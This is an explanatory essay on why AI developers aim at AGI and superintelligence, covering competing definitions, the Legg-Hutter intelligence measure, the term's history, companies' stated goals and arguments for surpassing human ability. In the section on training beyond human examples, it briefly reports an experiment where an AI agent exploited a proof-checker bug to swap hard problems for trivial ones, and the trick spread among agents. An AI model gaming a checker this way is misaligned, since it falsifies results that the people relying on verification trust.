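# Why AI companies aim at artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

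## What do AGI and superintelligence mean, and how did they become company goals?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system far more capable than people across nearly all of them. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), say they are trying to build AGI, and some now say the same of superintelligence. Both terms predate their use as company goals. A small group of researchers took up the idea of AGI in the early 2000s, when many of their colleagues considered it embarrassing, and one of them later co-founded DeepMind.

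In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) find no agreed definition of AGI and note that the leading developers have each promoted their own. The definitions differ widely, so a claim that AGI is five years away, or already here, depends on whose definition the speaker is using.

### Generality and level

Discussions of AGI often conflate how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two with a pair of examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word in a text) were general but barely articulate. Chatbots built on them would attempt a poem, a recipe or a tax question, but handled many such requests badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told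 Musser that many people who now say AGI really mean superintelligence. He considers generality alone enough for AGI, so he thinks it arrived with the language models.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues turned the two dimensions into a grid in *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper. The rows give levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples below are theirs, and the last column shows their judgement as of September 2023.

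| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | paid human workers behind an online interface |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
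| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none (this cell is ASI) |

Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 only because they do not count it as AI. On performance alone, it would be at the same level as AlphaFold.

The grid's percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. A general system must reach its level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The rating describes what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, but they expect the share to be very high, though less than 100%.

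That gap matters because much of the argument about AGI is about breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five levels instead. With only two columns, a model that can do just over half of mental tasks could be placed in the same cell as one that can do nearly all of them.

### Which humans, and at what?

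OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition is measurable and does not depend on how the system works internally. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that defining AGI by economic value seems to require a system to be deployed before it can qualify. They place the Charter's threshold at about Level 4 of their own scale, well above most other definitions, which they place at Level 2. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a different description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy.

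Google DeepMind researchers measure AGI against the ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plot where the system falls among the people on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone in it. A score below the median on even one faculty would count as a significant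 weakness.

When AI is compared with a "human", the word can mean several things. Fletcher and Khan list some of them: the best person at each task, a random person, an average person or, in some discussions, all of humanity.

Imagine a system that does every mental task just as well as the median adult. It writes a clear letter, keeps a household budget and picks up a new card game in an evening. By the definition of Genewein and colleagues it is an AGI. It fails OpenAI's Charter. Employers buy translation, bookkeeping and programming from people with training in them, and the median adult has no training in most of these trades and would not outperform the people who practise them. On a strict reading it fails Level 2 of Morris and colleagues as well, since that level sets a machine translator against people who can translate. (Genewein and colleagues treat their own definition and Level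 2 as the same thing, which passes over the difference.)

A system with professional skill at most office jobs but no capacity to learn anything new could satisfy the Charter, if it worked with little supervision and office jobs made up enough of the economy. But it would fall below the human median in learning, one of the faculties Burnell and colleagues list, and it would lack an ability that Morris and colleagues consider a prerequisite for generality.

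Definitions of artificial superintelligence (ASI) differ even more. Morris and colleagues' Level 5 requires a general system that outperforms every individual. Genewein and colleagues require one that outperforms large, well-organised groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. An ASI would have to do better reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a limit the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. A system that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI under their definition, though Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence.

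### A scale without a human mark

Genewein and colleagues can leave their boundaries rough because they think of intelligence as a continuum, an idea they take from a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, animal or person. They began from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

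Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent: any rule that takes the history of what it has observed, done and received so far, and produces the next action. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing keys.
- **μ** is one environment, in effect a task with its rules. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, on condition that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
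- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit halves it, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description a weight of about one in a million.
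- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score: expected reward times weight, added up over all environments.

The weights are necessary because nobody can weight infinitely many tasks equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler tasks more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Test writers mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter conclude that a preference for simplicity is part of what people mean by intelligence.

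The measure can score a specialist below a clumsy learner, as an example with invented numbers shows. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 on a single 20-bit task and nothing on any other scores about 0.000001. A clumsy learner that earns a reward of only 0.1 on a single 10-bit task scores about 0.0001, a hundred times more. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

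AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by how simple it is and how well it fits the agent's experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

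The formula does not refer to people. A human is just another agent π with its own score, and the sum has no threshold, bend or ceiling at that score. Anyone who thinks of intelligence in this way will regard human-level AI as an intermediate point on a longer scale. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." The mathematics supports a narrower claim, that the scale continues above people. It does not determine how much effort each further step takes or how far up a buildable machine could go, which are questions about engineering and physics.

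Any real test of the measure would be an approximation, because nobody can compute K exactly. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for highly capable agents but admit that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematics. Without the razor, the weights need some other justification, and the ranking depends on them. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the score literally, and they allow that it could be restricted to tasks of present or future human interest. Human interests would then affect the choice of tasks, but human performance would still not be a reference point on the scale.

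### From the imitation game to the Charter

The ambition is older than the vocabulary. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. The researchers who planned the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where AI began as a field, conjectured that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts. Some at the workshop wanted to call the subject "complex information processing". Confidence ran high for years afterwards. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a leading figure of that generation, predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

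Researchers succeeded at single tasks instead, and by the 1990s talk of thinking machines could damage a career. "People thought you were a nutcase," Goertzel told Musser. The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The AI researchers who later made the term popular had not read him.

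Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" while looking for a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 they were editing a collection on powerful, broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too provocative. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.) The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the name expressed frustration with a field focused on projects like Deep Blue, and a wish to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, found the term insulting because it seemed to her to split researchers into those with a serious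 purpose and everyone else, even though some of the "narrow" work on games later helped advance the whole field.

Legg took the goal into business when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The following year, he listed the company as his affiliation on *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), which tried to turn the universal measure into a usable test. Legg and Veness argued that without a precise definition of intelligence, researchers seeking to build general machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Legg also co-authored all three Google DeepMind papers on definitions discussed above, and Hutter joined him on *From AGI to ASI*. Much of the company's present vocabulary comes from the work these two researchers did when the goal was unfashionable.

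OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) describes its first purpose as working out how AI could best serve humanity, and presents the Charter of April 2018 as a change of direction that put OpenAI "all-in on AGI". The Charter commits the organisation to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and warns that this will take substantial resources. OpenAI's daily work was still far from this goal. In a written statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives that same month, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, said that much of its research advanced AI "in specific areas", such as a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. Eight years later, Genewein and colleagues described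 human-level AGI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations over the next decade.

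## What do the developers say they want to build, and why?

AI developers publish their aims in charters, founders' essays and, in some cases, job notices and letters to staff. OpenAI restated its aim three times in 2026. *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared in April. *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, followed in June, and a third statement came in November. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave his reasons in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. Mark Zuckerberg did the same for Meta in *The Future is for Everyone* in August.

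Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* covered the launch of Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025. A 2026 article from Taiwan's udn, *下一代AI戰場／「超越工業革命」 美中競逐AGI*, collected recent statements by Chinese developers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out his view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Elon Musk's xAI announced their goals when they launched. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described his goals in a conference speech.

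| Developer | Goal | Who stated it, and when | Reason offered | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI, 2018; Altman, April 2026 | Prosperity and new science | All of humanity |
| OpenAI | "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | People can pursue their own goals, and power stays widely spread | Every individual |
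| Google DeepMind | AGI with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" | Hassabis, July 2026 | Advances in medicine, energy and materials; perhaps an end to scarcity | All of humanity |
| Anthropic | A safe transition to "powerful AI" | Amodei, October 2024 | Gains in health and science, if developers manage the risks | Humanity |
| Meta | "personal superintelligence" | Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Individual empowerment and invention | Everyone, through free or affordable access |
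| Microsoft | "humanist superintelligence" | Mustafa Suleyman, November 2025, in Outlook Business | Advanced AI should serve people | People and humanity |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Launch announcement, July 2023 | Knowledge itself | No particular group |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, as its only product | Launch announcement, June 2024 | The founders consider it the most important technical problem of the time | No particular group |
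| DeepSeek | AGI | Job notice, June 2026, in udn | None reported | None reported |
| Zhipu | The next technical high ground of AGI | Tang Jie's letter to staff, 2026, in udn | To test the limits of present technology | None reported |
| MiniMax | AGI | Yan Junjie, 2026, in udn | None reported | None reported |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence, with AGI as a step towards it | Wu, September 2025 | Relief from routine work, then scientific discoveries | Humanity |

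### OpenAI: an AGI for humanity, then one for each person

Under its Charter, OpenAI can fulfill its mission without building AGI itself, if its work helps others build it. The company also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Neither the April statement nor the June one repeats this promise. Altman now expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment.

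The term "AGI" appears twelve times in OpenAI's Charter and only twice in *Our principles*. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the German technology site heise took this as a change of direction, concluding that Altman had played down AGI as the ultimate goal and turned to present questions of wealth and political power. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki used the term again when they listed three main goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone. In November, OpenAI wrote about superintelligence instead, and proposed limits on how far it should surpass people. OpenAI's vocabulary changes so quickly that no single document settles what the company is aiming at.

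OpenAI's emphasis has shifted steadily from benefiting humanity as a whole in 2018 to benefiting the individual user by 2026. Altman describes a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding that power in a decentralised way. OpenAI's preference for decentralisation dates back to its launch in 2015, when Musk said that many AIs would probably be better than a small number.

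Altman and Pachocki do not define a personal AGI. They reject a future in which AI automates everything, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous, and they expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. AGI as the Charter defines it would leave some room for this, but not much, because the definition covers most valuable work, though not all of it.

Their first goal is to automate AI research. They believe that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they think keeping AI aligned with human intent will also require AI's help.

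### Google DeepMind: intelligence as a tool for science

Hassabis has explained his company's purpose in much the same way since he helped found it. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the plan from the first day was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. AGI is therefore a means, and the July essay puts science and medicine first among its uses. Hassabis expects AGI to speed up drug discovery and lead to new clean energy sources and materials, and he says resources might one day stop limiting human progress.

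Hassabis sets the bar for AGI above the median-human standard used by his own researchers, Genewein and colleagues. He requires AGI to have every cognitive capability of the brain, including original thought. In February 2026 he proposed a test that the median adult and nearly every physicist would fail. An AI system would be given only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901, to see whether it could derive, unprompted, the papers Albert Einstein published in 1905.

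Others at Google think AGI may take a different form. In September 2026 the company opened the DeepMind Institute, which *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes as a forum for research on how AGI will affect society. One of the institute's essays, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, a developer could build AGI without training a single model that qualifies as AGI.

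Hassabis suggests that AGI's impact could "perhaps" be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". The economist Noah Smith, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, worked out what this would mean for incomes. American living standards rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times that gain in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of 48% a year. Hassabis gives no calculation, and his "perhaps" suggests that he meant the phrase as an indication of scale.

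He does not use the word "superintelligence" in his essay, but Google DeepMind's researchers do use it. udn presented *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, as Google's blueprint for the next generation of AI. A research paper is weaker evidence of a company's goal than a statement by its chief executive, but this one shows that people inside the company are already planning for what comes after AGI.

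### Meta, Microsoft and the move to superintelligence

Meta describes its goal as superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence. In a letter published on 30 July 2025, whose opening is reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and that superintelligence was in sight. He called his version personal superintelligence, meaning one that each user would direct. VentureBeat read the letter as a dig at OpenAI and other firms that concentrate on automating work.

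In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg writes that "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence." He argues that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, so a machine that answers questions soon runs out of useful work, but there is no limit to the number of valuable things a machine could invent to help that person. He predicts more employment over time, and CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* reports that he expects companies to become smaller and more numerous.

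Zuckerberg's examples include both invention and automation, and the two sometimes overlap. Some are inventions, such as new crystal structures for augmented-reality glasses. Others are chores, such as planning the recipes he bakes with his daughter at weekends and ordering the ingredients, which his agent does for him. He also looks forward to people starting businesses without having to build large teams. The AI system would help these founders invent, but it would also automate the work of programmers and bookkeepers they no longer need to hire. Whether employment rises then depends on how many new businesses appear, which Zuckerberg predicts but does not demonstrate.

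Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, rejected the distinction. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", and that controllable AI tools could deliver scientific breakthroughs without it.

Zuckerberg also promises equal access, and says Meta will offer free versions of its AI to billions of people. But it will sell extra computing power through a continuous auction, which he expects to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. An auction measures value by what people will pay, so a wealthy user's wishes would count for more. He promises strong privacy too, although Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction people have with the service.

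Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, told the press in November 2025 that the team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people. Outlook Business reported that Microsoft was also signalling greater self-sufficiency in AI research and hardware. Microsoft therefore also had the ordinary commercial aim of relying less on others for a technology central to its products.

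"Personal", "humanist" and "safe" address the fears that a few people will own superintelligence, that it will not serve human interests, and that it will be dangerous, respectively. The adjectives mostly describe how the developer intends the system to be used or to behave, rather than how capable it will be. All three companies are aiming for a level of capability further off than AGI.

### AGI as a goal in China

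udn reports that Chinese developers used to put more weight on practical applications than their American rivals did, and that several have recently begun to stress AGI. DeepSeek announced in June 2026 that it would at least double its staff, and its notice described humanity as being on the eve of AGI. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on strategic investment and push against the physical and algorithmic limits of current technology. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, said he would take no pay until his company achieved AGI. For DeepSeek, at least, the goal is older than this account suggests, since the hedge fund behind the company named AGI as its purpose in 2023.

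Unlike the American essays, these statements contain little about medicine, abundance or who would benefit. This is partly because they had different audiences. A recruitment notice and a letter to staff are meant to attract and motivate engineers, while Hassabis and Zuckerberg were also writing for governments and the public. Alibaba's Wu, speaking at a public conference, gave reasons much closer to theirs. A job notice alone doesn't show that DeepSeek has no wider purpose.

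### Reasons to build it and reasons to share it

Much of what Meta and OpenAI offer as a reason for building superintelligence is a reason for distributing it, and assumes that it will exist. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article that the defining question was not whether superintelligence would exist but who would have access to it. Altman makes the same assumption when he presents a choice between concentrated and decentralised power.

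If superintelligence is coming regardless, people who fear concentrated power have reason to want a developer that will share the technology. Zuckerberg uses this argument against his competitors. In a passage quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he says that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, and warns about the balance of power if those labs lead. But the argument gives no reason to want superintelligence in the first place. It also becomes less convincing with each company that uses it, because the developers who call the technology inevitable are among the few organisations able to build it.

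Hassabis relies less on the argument that AGI is inevitable. He describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race, which he thinks is moving faster than anyone's understanding of the technology. But his case for AGI rests on the advances it could bring in cures, energy and materials, which would be reasons to build it even if nobody else were trying. This argument is easier to test, because one can ask whether those advances require AGI and how much AGI would speed them up.

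### Developers and researchers who avoid the term

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he finds imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and running in millions of copies, which is well beyond the median human. He bases much of his case on what such systems could do for biology and medicine.

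Ben Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, prefers the term "transformative AI", and Fletcher and Khan describe his test for it. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The test avoids arguments about the nature of intelligence, but it brings Anthropic close to OpenAI, which also measures AI against paid work in its Charter.

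Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, objects to the concept of artificial general intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, so neither people nor machines with human abilities should be called "general". He still wants to build machines as intelligent as people, but disagrees with the methods most developers use. He founded a company to pursue what he calls advanced machine intelligence.

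### Counts of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

Two surveys recorded what AGI projects said about their goals before the present boom. In 2017 Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research group, searched openly published material for groups working towards AGI, including some that did not use the term. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, were among the largest. The most common stated goals were humanitarian, such as benefiting humanity, and what Baum called intellectualist, meaning the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

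The method could record only what projects chose to publish, so a group that mainly wanted to make money but wrote about helping humanity would have counted as humanitarian.

Five of the eleven developers in the table did not exist in 2020: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The scale of the work has also changed, and Meta alone has a capital budget of $145 billion for 2026, most of it for data centres, according to CBS News. The American companies still use mostly humanitarian language in their public statements. It has become rarer for developers to present knowledge as a goal in itself, though xAI is the clearest exception. Most now present discovery as a way to achieve cures and growth.

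### What a mission statement can show about motive

Outsiders can hold a developer to the goals it publishes. For example, OpenAI promised in 2018 to assist a rival, and that promise is missing from its 2026 statements, though readers can't tell why from the text alone.

Mission statements also serve the interests of the companies that publish them. Fletcher and Khan call developers' definitions of AGI political instruments, because they draw attention to certain abilities and help to legitimise a business model. Altman writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power despite its relatively small revenue because it believes in universal prosperity. The Decoder saw the principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions and, probably, an indirect reply to criticism of its deal with the Pentagon. Platformer called Zuckerberg's essay "facile" and "self-serving".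 Open models and cheap access do suit Meta, which has struggled to keep up with its rivals. These benefits don't make the stated reasons false, since people can sincerely believe arguments that are also profitable for them.

Hassabis writes that even the experts disagree about what will happen. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis didn't say what they disagree about, which is whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. Hassabis has also told the Wall Street Journal, as 程 reports, that curing major diseases is the most effective way to win public acceptance of AI, so medicine is both a reason for building AGI and a way of persuading people to accept it.

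In a published conversation with Manyika, Hassabis discusses why science matters to him and says he has always had a deep desire to understand the world. That may well be why he wanted to build AGI, but it does not explain why Google pays for it.

Contracts can be more informative than essays because the parties expect to be held to them. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Under their agreement, Microsoft would no longer benefit from OpenAI's work once OpenAI reached AGI, so both companies had a financial stake in the definition. The profit threshold shows that the public definition of AGI did not determine the financial terms, but it does not prove that OpenAI's real aim was profit. A contract needs a threshold that outsiders can verify, and profits are far easier to verify than intelligence.

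Actions that require a sacrifice are even better evidence, although the size of the sacrifice can be hard to judge. Yan has given up his salary, but a founder's shares are usually worth far more. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and that this really set it back against competitors, but so far only OpenAI has estimated by how much.

The company that owns the technology may also not follow the founder's purpose. According to thezvi, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on conditions meant to rule out military uses of its work. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned.

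## Why aim beyond human ability instead of stopping at it?

Several developers say outright that they intend to surpass human experts, though a developer that wanted only cures, clean energy and economic growth could plan to stop at matching them. The expectation that machines would overtake people is about as old as the field of AI. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do".

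Stopping exactly at the human level would also be awkward. Current models already beat people at many tasks and fall short at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the human median on all tasks to be superhuman at many of them. To avoid that, a developer would have to deliberately make the system worse at the tasks it does best.

People who expect machines to far exceed human ability make three arguments. One is that human ability is an arbitrary point on a scale, another is that software has advantages over brains, and the oldest, from 1965, is that clever machines would build cleverer ones. These arguments are about what is possible and likely. They do not show that anyone should want such machines, but a developer who accepts them will plan for human-level AI as a stage along the way.

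### The human level as an arbitrary point

The philosopher David Chalmers gave this argument a careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ runs roughly as follows:

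1. Intelligence varies along a scale that continues above the human level.
2. Developers will reach the human level by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to get more intelligent systems.
3. Nothing will prevent them from improving it. (Chalmers calls the things that might, such as war, loss of interest or a deliberate ban, "defeaters".)
4. Therefore, soon after reaching the human level, developers will pass it.

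Legg and Hutter's formula supports premise 1, since it gives human performance no special place. But it is only one definition, and the premise needs a single scale for ranking both people and machines. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained after a talk that Chalmers would not define his three levels. The published paper does define them, but it assumes a measure that assigns every system one number, which Chalmers admits is a simplification. If a system proves theorems better than any mathematician but learns a new card game more slowly than a child, there is no single answer to whether it is above the human level.

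In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, made a more basic objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a setting, which for people includes a body, an upbringing and a culture full of books and tools. A person raised outside any culture would achieve little with the same brain. So a better brain in an unchanged setting would soon be limited by it.

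One reply to Chollet's objection is that the setting can improve too. Language models absorb much of human culture from their training text. Genewein and colleagues describe how AI systems could then add to it, with each generation leaving tools, proofs, notes and simulators for the next, and compare this to human cultural evolution. The objection therefore counts more against a sudden leap by one isolated machine than against gradual improvement in AI systems and their tools.

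Premise 2 depends on how developers reach the human level. The New Atlantis, reporting on a talk by Chalmers, notes that biological reproduction and brain emulation are not extendible methods. Parents can produce a human-level intelligence, but doing so does not teach them how to produce a more intelligent one, and copying a brain faithfully has the same problem. Programming is a better candidate, and LessWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* points out that all known software seems improvable.

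Language models are a harder case. Developers can keep improving them with more computing power and better algorithms, but the models begin by imitating text that people wrote. A perfect imitator would write like a human, so premise 2 holds for language models only if they can somehow surpass their examples.

### How training can exceed its human examples

A system can surpass its teachers if it learns from outcomes that can be checked. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating strong human players. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and began with random moves.

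AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. At each turn, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search then looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, the training program adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search had chosen, which made later searches stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught network won more games.

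The rules of Go determine who has won, whether or not any human would have chosen the winning moves. A program trained on wins and losses can therefore keep improving after it surpasses the best human player.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same principle to computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the model builds on the best versions in the next round. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and with improvements to chip circuits. One of its algorithms multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. In mathematics, a program called Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a system can reliably find out whether a proof is correct even if no person has written it before.

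The method works only as well as the check. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents reported this and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Much human work, such as reforming a school or choosing a research question, has no quick check.

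Training on checked outcomes therefore supports premise 2 for games, programming and much of mathematics, but leaves it uncertain elsewhere. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, suspects a deeper limit, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier. A model trained on the same amount of text, but only on knowledge from before Newton, would lack the concepts needed for general relativity and may have no way to invent them. His co-authors treat this as an open question.

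### The advantages of software over brains

The second argument does not need any single system to be a genius:

1. Some limits on human thinking, such as slow reading and the impossibility of copying a memory, do not apply to software.
2. Software's advantages in these respects grow with computing power.
3. The available computing power will keep growing.
4. Therefore, once software matches one person, software running in quantity will outperform people.

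Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages:

- **Input and output:** a language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed:** more computing power can run each step faster, or more steps at once.
- **Memory:** a model can hold far more in mind than a person, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Change of hardware:** a program can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
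- **Exact copying:** developers can duplicate a system with everything it has learned, then pause, store or restart the copies.
- **Shared experience:** copies can pass each other full records of what they have done, and even the adjustments they made in learning from it.

The last two have no human equivalent. Once a developer has trained one competent AI tax lawyer, it needs only the computers to run a thousand copies of it, whereas a country that needs a thousand more human tax lawyers must train each of them for years.

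Chalmers, however, does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, does only things he could do himself, but faster. Extra copies of an AI system help most when a job splits into independent parts, such as testing ten thousand candidate programs, and less when each step depends on the one before.

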